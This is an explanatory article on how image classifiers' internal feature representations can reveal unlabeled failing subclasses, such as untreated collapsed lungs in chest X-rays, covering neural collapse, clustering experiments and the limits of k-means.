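# Using internal representations to find unlabeled subclasses and the causes of misclassification in image classifiers

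## Unlabeled subclasses and what a classifier's internal representation is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into categories after training on labeled examples. The categories tend to be broad, and each includes several recognizable kinds of image. A classifier can do well on a category as a whole and still fail on one kind of image within it. If nobody labeled that kind separately, ordinary test results will not show the failure. Researchers have therefore looked for these failing groups, and for the causes of the errors, in the numbers that the network computes for each image before it chooses a category.

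A much-studied case is the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a public reproduction of CheXNet, a network for reading chest X-rays, on the US National Institutes of Health's CXR14 collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) for collapsed lung was 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a drain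 but only 0.77 on patients without one. A detector is supposed to find patients with an untreated collapsed lung, which can be fatal, whereas patients with a drain already have their diagnosis and treatment.

In this example, "collapsed lung" is the class, meaning the category that the classifier learned to predict. It is called a superclass when contrasted with finer groups. Collapsed lungs with a drain and collapsed lungs without one are subclasses, which are recognizable kinds of image within a class that have no label of their own in the training data. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog class that contains Labradors and Chihuahuas. Most people can quickly tell cats from dogs, but naming the breed takes time and specialist knowledge. Subclass labels are often missing for this reason, and also because nobody may know beforehand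 which subclasses exist. Hidden stratification is a difference in a model's performance between unlabeled subclasses. The term comes from genetics, where it describes unrecognized variation within a population, according to *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon).

The drain is a spurious cue, an image feature that often appears with the label in the data but is not what the label means. Seah (2021) explains that drains and collapsed lungs are strongly correlated in many public X-ray collections because drains are a common treatment for collapsed lungs. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, so the network can learn to detect the bright tube of the drain instead of the thin rim of air that indicates a collapsed lung.

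Developers normally judge a classifier on a held-out test set of images that they kept out of training. This can expose a model that has only memorized its training images, but not one that relies on drains, because the test images come from the same source and have the same correlation and missing labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed lungs in their test set had a drain, so the easier subclass dominated the overall figure. That share may be too high. If all three AUCs use the same comparison images, the overall AUC must be the weighted average of the other two, and 0.87 fits a share of about 60% (80% would give 0.91). In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) list 1,692 drains among 2,665 collapsed lungs in the collection's standard test split, or 63%. Either way, most of the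 positive cases were patients whom doctors had already treated.

A classifier can have a high average score and still fail on every image in a small subclass. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine doctors and a model that each detect 95% of cancers, where 5% of the cancers belong to a rare, aggressive type. The model could miss every aggressive cancer, detect all the others, and still score 95%.

Other studies have also found the drain result, though the size of the gap varies considerably. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models on a different collection, CheXpert, and had two students label the drains. Their AUC was 0.85 on test images with drains and 0.77 on those without. On CXR14 images, the same models had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, using features from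 MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text. However, their drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from an automatic detector, which had missed a drain in three of five images they inspected by eye.

### From an image to a point in feature space

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A network such as the one in CheXNet passes this grid through a long series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. The early layers respond to small local patterns such as edges and textures, and the later ones respond to larger structures. Pedersen and colleagues saw some sign of this with drains. They attached a small classifier to each of a network's 16 building blocks and tracked how confident each classifier's predictions were. The confidence curves for images with and without drains stayed low and stable until block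 13, and then separated.

The last of these layers produces a stack of small maps. In DenseNet-121, the design behind CheXNet, there are 1,024 of them, and each records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. A pooling step then replaces every map with its average. What remains is a list of 1,024 numbers, z = (z₁, …, z₁₀₂₄), which is the image's feature vector. "Features" and "representation" are two names for the same list. The layer that holds it is the penultimate layer, because only one step of calculation follows. That step is linear: the network multiplies each feature by a weight for the class in question, adds up the results and adds a constant,

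s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b.

A fixed formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability between 0 and 1. A probability above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

Each image thus corresponds to a point in a 1,024-dimensional feature space. The distance between two images a and b is usually measured as the straight-line distance, √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …), with one term for each feature. Two images are close when the network computes nearly the same numbers for both, which may not match what a person would call similar. Two X-rays that look alike to a layman can be far apart if a small detail changes many features. X-rays that differ in overall brightness can be close if training has made the features insensitive to brightness.

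The final score is a single number, so it discards most of the information in the feature vector. In an invented example with two features, the first rises with the amount of air outside the lung and the second with the visibility of a tube. Both weights are 1, the constant is −3, and a positive score counts as a detection. A treated patient at (2, 3) scores 2, so the model detects the collapsed lung. An untreated patient at (2, 0) scores −1, so the model misses the collapse. A healthy patient at (0, 0) scores −3. The untreated and healthy patients both have negative scores, but in feature space the untreated patient is separate from both of the others, at a distance of 2 from the healthy patient and 3 from the treated one. If many untreated patients were near (2, 0), an algorithm could group them without any labels for drains. Features in real networks seldom have such clear meanings, and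 a subclass may not gather in one place.

### Three ways of finding a failing subclass

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues distinguish three ways of searching, and they tried each of them on medical images.

In schema completion, experts list in advance all the subclasses they consider important and label them in the test set. Researchers found a second case of hidden stratification this way, in a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the data by location and appearance. The model's sensitivity, the share of real fractures that it detects, was 0.981 overall, but 0.911 on the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 0.900 on the 38 fractures with a subtle appearance. The model missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of those were cervical, although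 cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

These counts are small, but the differences in sensitivity were statistically significant. The differences in AUC were not, according to a longer, peer-reviewed version of the study with the same title (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), so someone who compared the subclasses by AUC alone could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues also considered whether some subclass will look bad by chance if a class is divided into enough pieces. They trained a network on the 20 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of everyday images, without using the labels for the five subclasses in each class. Accuracy on the worst subclass could fall more than 30 percentage points below that of the whole class. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random within each class, the variance between the five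 groups shrank by 66% on average, so most of the unevenness followed real differences between kinds of image.

A schema can contain only the categories its author thinks of. A new treatment may leave marks on images that no existing list includes, and the lists keep growing. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon cite a collection of skin images with over 2,000 diagnostic categories that still had none for ink markings on the skin, which have misled similar models. Testing each category properly could also take more images than the training set holds. An easier substitute is to divide patients by what the hospital has already recorded, such as age and sex. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with an automatic search on chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes. The search consistently found groups on which the classifier was right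 less than 60% of the time, while it was right about 90% of the time on most groups. Dividing the patients by the recorded attributes found no group on which the classifier did that badly.

Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through CheXNet's false positives and false negatives and noticing how many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. Images without drains might be common among the missed cases only because they are common everywhere, so the auditor has to compare the correct predictions with the incorrect ones. The radiologist then labeled the collapsed lungs in the test set for drains, which allowed the team to calculate the two AUCs. These provided evidence of a systematic error, which the pattern among selected mistakes could not do alone. A systematic error is a markedly higher error rate across all images that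 share a describable property.

An audit needs no list of subclasses, and the model's actual behavior guides the search. But an audit depends heavily on what the auditor notices. A person can review only a modest number of images, so in practice audits find fairly large effects. A rare subclass may produce too few errors for anyone to see a pattern, even if the model nearly always fails on it. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where the dangerous variants of a disease are often rare.

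The remaining approach, algorithmic measurement, leaves the first step of the search to a program. A typical program groups images with similar features into clusters and checks whether the model makes more errors in some clusters than in others. Later researchers call such programs slice discovery methods, where a slice is any set of images that the method returns as a candidate failing group, whether or not it matches a real subclass. This approach depends much less on what an expert expects or happens to notice, but a person still has to look at each slice and work out what its images have in common. The search also fails if the features do not separate the subclass from other images, and no analysis of images can find a subclass that has no visible sign in them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues got mixed results with a simple clustering method, which separated chest X-rays with drains fairly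 well but did poorly on X-rays of limbs.

### Two questions about the features

The usefulness of algorithmic search depends on whether a network's features can reveal which subclasses exist and why the model misclassifies images from one of them.

Early evidence is mixed on whether a classifier's features separate unlabeled subclasses. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) builds a method on the observation that features "often carry information about unlabeled subclasses". Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues projected the features of one of their chest X-ray models into two dimensions. Scans with collapsed lungs were clearly separate from other scans, but collapsed lungs with and without drains overlapped much more. Projection can hide a separation that exists in the full feature space, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that every important subclass forms a distinct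 cluster.

The second question is harder, because identifying a failing group does not show why the model fails on it. The low AUC on patients without chest tubes could mean that the model relies on the tube. It could also mean that untreated collapses are smaller and harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists commonly miss small ones. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested both explanations in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*. They ran a public version of CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down. When only the collapsed lungs had tubes, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. When only the images without a collapsed lung had tubes, it fell to between 0.48 and 0.59. Small size cannot explain this drop, because even the largest collapses, with a gap of more than 2 cm, scored 0.55, barely better than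 guessing. On a separate set of emergency X-rays without any tubes, the model scored 0.72, against 0.96 for the consensus of three trainee radiologists, so the images contained enough information for a diagnosis.

This is good evidence that the tube was a large part of the cause. Rudolph and colleagues had it because medical students had gone through all 6,258 images and recorded the tubes and the size of each collapse. For most classifiers nobody has done that work, so any evidence about the cause has to come from the model and its features.

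## Why a network trained on coarse labels still separates subclasses

A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats gains nothing by keeping Labradors apart from Chihuahuas. The training loss, which is the number that training reduces, makes this exact. For a single image the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network outputs a probability for every breed, and the probability of "dog" is the sum over all the dog breeds. For a picture of a Labrador,

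−log p(Labrador) = −log p(dog) − log p(Labrador | dog).

For a photo of a Labrador, a network trained only on the labels "dog" and "cat" has the loss −log p(dog). Training on breeds adds the term −log p(Labrador | dog), which is large when the network confuses one breed of dog with another. Coarse labels leave this term out, so a network can confuse the breeds completely without any increase in its loss. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss in this way to compare training on fine and coarse labels.

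Networks often separate unlabeled subclasses. This is surprising because research on the late stages of training suggests that differences within a class should disappear.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they called neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The penultimate-layer features of each class draw together around the class average, and the class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart. If a class shrank to a single point, a Labrador and a Chihuahua both labeled "dog" would have the same feature vector, and no algorithm could separate them from those features.

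Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, give the usual measure of this shrinkage, NC1. It compares the scatter of images within classes to the scatter of the class averages. For C classes, let h be the feature vector of an image, μ_c the average feature vector of class c, and μ the average of all the images. Then

W = the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the images in each class, and then over the classes,

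B = the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over the classes,

NC1 = Tr(W B†) / C.

The matrix B† is the pseudo-inverse of B, so multiplying by it acts like division, and Tr sums the diagonal entries of the result. With a single feature, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by both C and the variance between class averages. NC1 falls toward 0 in neural collapse.

NC1 measures the spread within classes relative to the distance between them. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) notes that it does not fall to zero when all the features shrink to one point, because the distances between the classes shrink as well. NC1 can also be tiny while the subclasses remain perfectly separate. For example, suppose there are two classes and one feature, and the images are split evenly between the values 4.5 and 5.5 in the first class and between −4.5 and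 −5.5 in the second. The variance within each class is 0.25 and the variance between the class averages is 25, so NC1, which is their ratio divided by the number of classes, is 0.005. If the values moved to 4.95 and 5.05 in the first class and to −4.95 and −5.05 in the second, NC1 would fall to 0.00005, but an algorithm that looked at one class at a time could still sort every image into the correct subclass. Clustering depends on the gap between subclasses relative to the scatter inside each one, and NC1 does not distinguish the gap from the scatter.

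Much of the theory of neural collapse also leaves out the images. The standard proofs simplify the problem by treating the features of each training image as free variables that training can set to any values. The loss then depends only on the labels, so the proofs cannot account for any influence of subclasses. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) included the data by analyzing a three-layer network. They proved that NC1, the measure of variation within classes, is approximately zero whenever the training loss and its gradient are small, and that how close it gets depends on the size of the remaining loss and gradient. Real training stops at a small loss above zero, so some variation within each class can survive. Their result limits the amount of this variation but not its arrangement.

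Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training images. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only on the training set and another that also found it on new images. Searches for failing groups normally use held-out images, so their success may depend partly on which finding applies to the network.

### Merging the classes of CIFAR-10

To test whether subclasses survive neural collapse, Yang and colleagues hid labels they already had. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color images in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs to make five labels: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. They then trained a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, on the five labels until it made no errors on the training images.

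NC1 fell toward zero, as neural collapse predicts, and the features formed five separate groups. Dogs and airplanes shared a merged label, so complete collapse would put a dog as close to an airplane as to another dog. To test this, Yang and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between the features of images from every pair of original classes. At the end of training, dogs were still closer to other dogs than to airplanes. Images within each original class had drawn together early in training, and the two original classes under each merged label approached each other only later.

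The researchers then plotted each merged class with t-SNE, a method that reduces points to two dimensions while keeping neighbors close together as far as possible. Each class showed two clusters that matched the two original classes. The clusters were still there in a much longer run of 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images.

Such plots can exaggerate or hide separations, so the team also measured how well the features could recover the missing labels. They reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, which gave ten substitute labels in total. They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the network's original features and tested it on new images with the real ten labels. It was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.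 A network that always identified the correct merged class but guessed between its two subclasses would be 50% accurate.

Yang and colleagues told the algorithm that each merged class had two parts, and they matched the clusters to the original classes in whichever way gave the highest score. The matching gave the algorithm little advantage, because clusters have no names and each pair can be matched in only two ways. Knowing the number of subclasses was a larger advantage, and someone searching for an unknown failure would not have it.

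A reverse experiment also showed that the images influence the features. The researchers randomly split each of the ten classes in two, giving 20 labels with no visible difference between the halves of a class. Early in training, the features moved toward ten clusters that matched the visible kinds of object instead of the labels. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart, but they were still closer to each other than to the other classes.

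The subclass structure also appeared in DenseNet-121, the design CheXNet uses, but not in VGG, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. VGG's features showed only neural collapse, even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. The strength of the subclass structure also varied with the learning rate and with weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

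### How training can leave subclasses apart

Yang and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that a network can separate subclasses without being given their labels. The data consist of four clusters in d dimensions. Each point x = μ + ξ is the center of its cluster, μ, plus random noise, ξ. The four centers are vectors of length τ at right angles to each other, and the noise has standard deviation κ in every direction. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1.

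The network has one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron r has a list of weights w_r and outputs σ(w_r · x), where σ(z) = z³/3 for values of z between −1 and 1. The network's prediction is the sum of these outputs. Training starts from small random weights and changes them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The hidden representation h(x) is the list of all m outputs. For any two points x₁ and x₂ from cluster 1 and any point x₃ from cluster 2, the theorem states that, with high probability after training,

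‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₃)‖.

In other words, points from the same cluster end up much closer together than points from different clusters with the same label.

In the proof, each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of all training points to a single neuron's weights. Points in the same cluster share a center, so their contributions in that direction reinforce each other, while their noise differs from point to point and adds up much less. The neuron therefore comes to depend more on the centers than on the noise, and gives similar outputs for all points in a cluster.

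Clusters 1 and 2 stay separate because of the random starting weights. About a quarter of the neurons start out responding positively to the center of cluster 1 and negatively to the center of cluster 2. Since the centers are at right angles, training changes the two responses almost independently, and their signs stay the same throughout the period the theorem covers. Fitting the label requires a positive total output for both clusters, but individual neurons can still respond to them differently.

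The theorem shows a possible mechanism, but its conditions are far from those of a real network. It covers a period of training when the neurons' responses are still small, so it does not prove that the separation survives neural collapse. It also holds only as the number of dimensions, d, becomes very large. Yang and colleagues give κ = 1 and τ = d^0.52 as an example of suitable values. The detailed version of the theorem requires 8κ√d/τ to be at most 1/8, so with these values d must be at least about 10⁹⁰.

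A simulation with more ordinary numbers supports the same idea. The researchers generated eight clusters of 500 points in 512 dimensions, merged them in pairs into four classes, and trained a small network for 1,000 steps. They measured subclass separation as the average squared distance between subclasses with the same label divided by the average squared distance within a subclass, so a ratio of 1 would mean no subclass structure. The ratio rose when the cluster centers were farther apart, the data had more dimensions, or the network had more neurons. It was lower for a pair of subclasses whose centers the researchers placed close together, so subclasses had to be sufficiently different in the data for the network to separate them.

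### What a difference in accuracy implies

A subclass on which the model does badly must differ from the rest of its class in feature space to some extent. This follows from how a classifier makes predictions and requires no theory of training. The prediction is a fixed function of the features, so feature space contains a region R in which the network predicts the class. Suppose the class has subclasses A and B, with accuracies a and b. Then R contains a fraction a of the images in A and a fraction b of those in B, so if the accuracies differ, the two subclasses must be distributed differently in feature space.

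The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same region. Since R is one such region,

TV(A, B) = max over all regions S of |P_A(S) − P_B(S)| ≥ |P_A(R) − P_B(R)| = |a − b|.

If the classifier's accuracy is 0.95 on A and 0.60 on B, the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.35. When A and B have equal numbers of images, the best rule for telling them apart is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which here is at least 67.5%. Guessing A whenever the classifier is right and B whenever it is wrong achieves 67.5%, the average of the 95% of A and 40% of B that it identifies correctly.

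An appendix to *No Subclass Left Behind* makes a similar argument based on the makeup of the correctly classified and misclassified groups. In its example, the two subclasses have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, so the better one makes up 60% of the correctly classified images and the worse one makes up 80% of the misclassified images. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.60, these figures would be 61% and 89%. The appendix assumes a problem with two classes, two subclasses of equal size, and accuracies from the training set. The bound on total variation needs none of these conditions, provided that the accuracies and the features come from the same images. It can therefore be applied to new images, where a network can have a large accuracy gap between subclasses even if it classifies all its training images correctly.

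The bound is a weak guarantee, however. Suppose the score for the class is normally distributed in each subclass, with the same spread. Accuracies of 0.95 and 0.60 would then put the two means 1.39 standard deviations apart. Two equal normal curves add up to a single peak unless their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so a histogram of all the scores would have only one peak. A clustering algorithm would have no gap at which to divide the class, unless the subclasses also differed in other features.

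Smaller gaps in detection rate guarantee even less. The hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested detected 91.1% of cervical fractures and, by calculation from their figures, about 99.1% of the others. That gap of 8 percentage points guarantees only that some rule can tell cervical fractures from the others with 54% accuracy on equal numbers of each.

Rare subclasses are harder still. If B made up 5% of the class and the accuracies were again 0.95 and 0.60, only 30% of the misclassified images would belong to B, even though the model would be eight times as likely to misclassify an image from B as one from A.

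Subclasses can be far apart in feature space and still have the same accuracy, for example if they differ only in a feature to which the final layer gives no weight. Yang and colleagues found clear separation in their merged classes even where the subclasses had no performance gap. A distinct cluster is therefore not evidence of a failure until someone measures its error rate.

### Natural classes and unrelated subclasses

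Merged CIFAR-10 is a favorable case for finding subclasses. Four of its five pairs combine a vehicle with an animal. Airplanes and dogs have so little in common that a network can hardly identify both with the same features. The easiest solution is probably to detect each separately and give both the same label at the end. Classes in practice normally contain things that resemble each other, so a network may need only the features they share.

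*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) explains the difference using cats and dogs. Some features are common to most dogs, while others are typical of one breed and so rarer in the data as a whole. A network trained with only the labels "cat" and "dog" can reach a low training loss by learning the common features alone. Breed labels would make the rarer features just as useful, because within a breed they are as frequent as the common ones.

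Yang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official classes of CIFAR-100, which group similar subclasses, and plotted the features. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed together but separate from the other invertebrates in their class. When they instead grouped the 100 subclasses into 20 classes at random, the subclasses were much easier to tell apart. They made these comparisons by eye, using plots of only a few classes.

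Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, measured the same effect more systematically. They used three datasets from BREEDS, a set of benchmarks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. BREEDS arranges ImageNet's categories in a hierarchy and groups them under a common heading only if they share some visual features. The three datasets are entity-13, living-17 and nonliving-26, where the number is the number of classes. The classes include "bird", "furniture", "bear" and "boat", and every class has four subclasses, each with about 1,300 training images.

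The researchers trained networks on the class labels alone. They took the features of held-out images at a chosen layer, scaled each feature vector to length 1, and clustered the images within each class using Ward's method. This method starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the scatter within clusters. They used between one and ten times as many clusters as true subclasses, to allow for structure finer than the ImageNet categories.

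Two scores compared the clusters with the true subclasses. Purity labels every image in a cluster with the cluster's most common subclass and counts the share of images that this gets right. It has the drawback that it rises automatically with the number of clusters and reaches 1 when every image has its own. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its subclass. The usual adjusted version is

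AMI = (I − E[I]) / (H − E[I]),

where E[I] is the mutual information to expect from random clusters of the same sizes, and H is the average of the uncertainty about the cluster and the uncertainty about the subclass. Random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

With the natural hierarchy, AMI was low but above zero at every layer. In a preliminary test with VGG-16, clusters from the penultimate layer had a purity of 0.368 on entity-13, 0.364 on living-17 and 0.377 on nonliving-26. Putting all the images of a class into one cluster would give a purity of 0.25. These clusters were a poor guide to the subclasses, though VGG-16 is not the best network for this purpose and the penultimate layer is not its best layer.

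Nguyen and Kornblith then reassigned the subclasses of entity-13 to its 13 classes at random, still with four in each, so a class might now combine unrelated objects. AMI rose considerably in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with the largest gains near the end of the network. The same change to living-17 also raised AMI. This is strong evidence that the similarity of the subclasses matters, because the experiment changed only how the labels grouped the images.

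Subclass separation improved after the reassignment even though accuracy on the 13 classes fell, from 92.2% to 88.3% for ResNet-50 and from 86.3% to 76.5% for VGG-16. A classifier's accuracy on its own task is therefore a poor indication of how well its features will separate subclasses.

A subclass that depends on a spurious cue could fit either case. Collapsed lungs with and without a drain form a natural class, since the underlying condition is the same. But a network that detects the drain in one group and the rim of air in the other has learned separate features for them, much as it would for airplanes and dogs. If the network has learned to detect only the drain, it has no feature for the collapsed lung in untreated patients, and their representations may lie among those of healthy patients.

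### Layer, loss and network design

The choice of layer affects how well clustering works. In Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments, AMI generally rose with depth. It was highest at the end of ResNet-50, but in VGG-16 it peaked at the first of the three final fully connected layers. This might help explain why Yang and colleagues found no subclasses in VGG, since they examined only the last layer before the output. However, they used a different version of the network and different images, so the results aren't directly comparable.

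Nguyen and Kornblith also trained a linear classifier on the true subclass labels at each layer. Its accuracy increased almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores went up and down, even between neighboring layers. A layer's features can contain enough information to identify a subclass even if the images in that subclass don't form a cluster. If two subclasses differ slightly in one feature, and all the images vary widely in a hundred others, a classifier trained with labels can find the one useful feature. A clustering algorithm, which doesn't use labels, will group the images mostly by the larger differences.

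Subclasses that are distinct in the middle layers of a network may merge by the final layers. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, studied a 177-layer implementation of ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing and accessories. At layer 49, the test images of bags formed two widely separated clusters, one of bags with a handle well above the body and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and appeared to be a single cluster by layer 163 or 173. Flat and high-heeled sandals also formed two groups in the middle layers, but these faded earlier than the bag clusters did. The network's task did not require it to distinguish types of bag, and it still classified 983 of 1,000 test bags correctly. The penultimate layer is a sensible default when searching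 for subclasses, but a subclass that doesn't appear there may still be visible at an earlier layer.

The loss function matters mainly near the output. Nguyen and Kornblith compared the usual logarithmic loss with squared error. AMI was similar for both losses through most of ResNet-50 but dropped in the last few layers under squared error. They suggest that those layers fit the training classes too closely.

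They also clustered images from four outside collections of flowers, pets, cars and land use seen from above. Networks trained with squared error again did worst. Networks trained on subclass labels did only slightly better than networks trained on class labels when the images were unfamiliar. The gap was larger for the pet collection, where many of the breeds had appeared among the training subclasses.

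Self-supervised methods train without labels, for example by teaching a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that the resulting features captured fine distinctions such as color, which neural collapse would tend to remove. The advantage was less clear in Nguyen and Kornblith's comparison. A network trained on ImageNet without labels formed purer clusters than networks trained with labels on the smaller BREEDS datasets, but a network trained with labels on all of ImageNet did better on the datasets with the finest categories, pets and cars.

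One of the main differences between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 is that ResNet-50 has normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a stable range. Adding these layers to VGG-16 raised AMI in its middle layers. Batch normalization, which rescales across a group of images, generally raised it more than layer normalization, which rescales each image separately. On average, batch normalization moved the AMI peak to an earlier layer without making it higher.

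Nguyen and Kornblith also tested a Vision Transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. Its highest AMI was below that of ResNet-50 on both the natural and the random version of entity-13. It was also less accurate, classifying 81.3% of images correctly on the natural version, against 92.2% for ResNet-50, and 72.6% against 88.3% on the random one, although the study describes the ResNets in this comparison as performing similarly. The Vision Transformer may have formed worse clusters because it had learned the task less well, and the training set of under 70,000 images was small for a network of this kind. The result is therefore too uncertain to show that transformers in general separate subclasses poorly.

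### Different clusters from each training run

A network starts from random weights, so training the same design on the same images gives a slightly different network each time. Nguyen and Kornblith trained three copies of each network. The AMI scores at each layer were nearly identical across the copies, but at most layers the copies grouped the images in substantially different ways.

The researchers measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two clusterings agree, across all pairs of images, on whether to group the pair together, corrected for chance agreement. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Ward's method always gives the same clusters for the same features, so the differences must have come from training the networks.

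Two clusterings can match the true subclasses equally well and still disagree with each other. For example, a class might have four subclasses of 50 images each. One copy of the network separates the first subclass from the other three, and another copy separates the second subclass from the rest. Both clusterings have a purity of 0.5, but their adjusted Rand index is −0.07, which means they agree slightly less than expected by chance. Each clustering isolates a real subclass, but a developer who saw only one clustering would learn about only one subclass.

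Agreement was much higher in the last layers when the classes consisted of unrelated subclasses, and the clusters also matched the true subclasses best in those layers. With natural classes, a failing group that appears in one copy of a network may not appear in another, even if both copies make the same errors. Retraining the classifier a few times and keeping the groups that recur is a reasonable precaution, though a group that appears only once may still be a real subclass.

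## Clustering a classifier's features within each class

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method called k-means, which divides images into a chosen number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers and assigns each image to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its images and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of the squared distances between the images and their cluster centers.

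The team applied k-means to the penultimate-layer features of the test images in a single class, such as all the X-rays labeled as collapsed lung. They ran it for each k from 2 to 5. In each run they ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer and took the two remaining clusters with the largest difference in error rate. Of these four pairs, the procedure returned the one whose centers were farthest apart in feature space, for a person to inspect.

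Among chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster and a reported 80% in the whole class. The high-error cluster was therefore the unusual one, and a radiologist looking through it would easily have noticed that most of the images showed no drain.

These percentages alone don't determine what share of the untreated patients the cluster contained. If the pair came from the run with k = 2, the two clusters make up the whole class, and their sizes can be calculated from the percentages and the share of the class with drains. With drains in 80% of the class, the high-error cluster would hold about 6% of the images and a quarter of those without a drain. With drains in 63% of the class, as in the collection's standard test split, it would hold about 31% of the images and 70% of those without a drain. The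 cluster could therefore have been useful for identifying the subclass while missing most of its images.

The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. The abnormal class includes cases with hardware, such as metal plates and screws, and cases of degenerative joint disease. The classifier performed much better on hardware (AUC 0.98) than on degenerative disease (AUC 0.76), but clustering did not separate the two well. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, while degenerative disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively.

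The rule for choosing the pair may be partly responsible. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal class, so if all these percentages refer to the same images, most of the degenerative cases must have been in clusters that the procedure did not return. Poor labels may also have contributed. A radiologist's review of the collection showed that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The other 40% were in the normal class, so a search of the abnormal class could not find them.

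The minimum cluster size helps protect against chance differences in error rate between clusters. If five clusters of 100 images each had the same true error rate of 20%, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would still average about 9 percentage points. But the minimum also excludes small subclasses. The hip-fracture data contained 81 cervical fractures and 38 subtle ones, so a cluster that matched either subclass perfectly would have fallen below the minimum.

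### Why k-means misses rare subclasses

Even without a minimum cluster size, k-means tends to overlook small groups, because it minimizes the sum of every image's squared distance to its cluster center, and most images are common ones. Suppose a class has 950 common images and 50 rare ones, described by two features. Half of the common images are bright and lie at (2, 0), the other half are dark and lie at (−2, 0), and the rare images all lie at (0, 5). With k = 2, giving the rare images their own cluster would leave all the common images together, each 2 units from their shared center, for a sum of 950 × 2² = 3,800. Splitting the common images by brightness and grouping the rare ones with either half would reduce the sum to about 1,312.

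The clustering that minimizes the k-means objective therefore divides the class by brightness, although the bright and dark images are only 4 units apart and the rare images are 5.4 units from both. Setting k to 3 would solve the problem here, but real features vary in many ways unrelated to the subclass of interest, and each can use up another cluster before k-means separates a small group.

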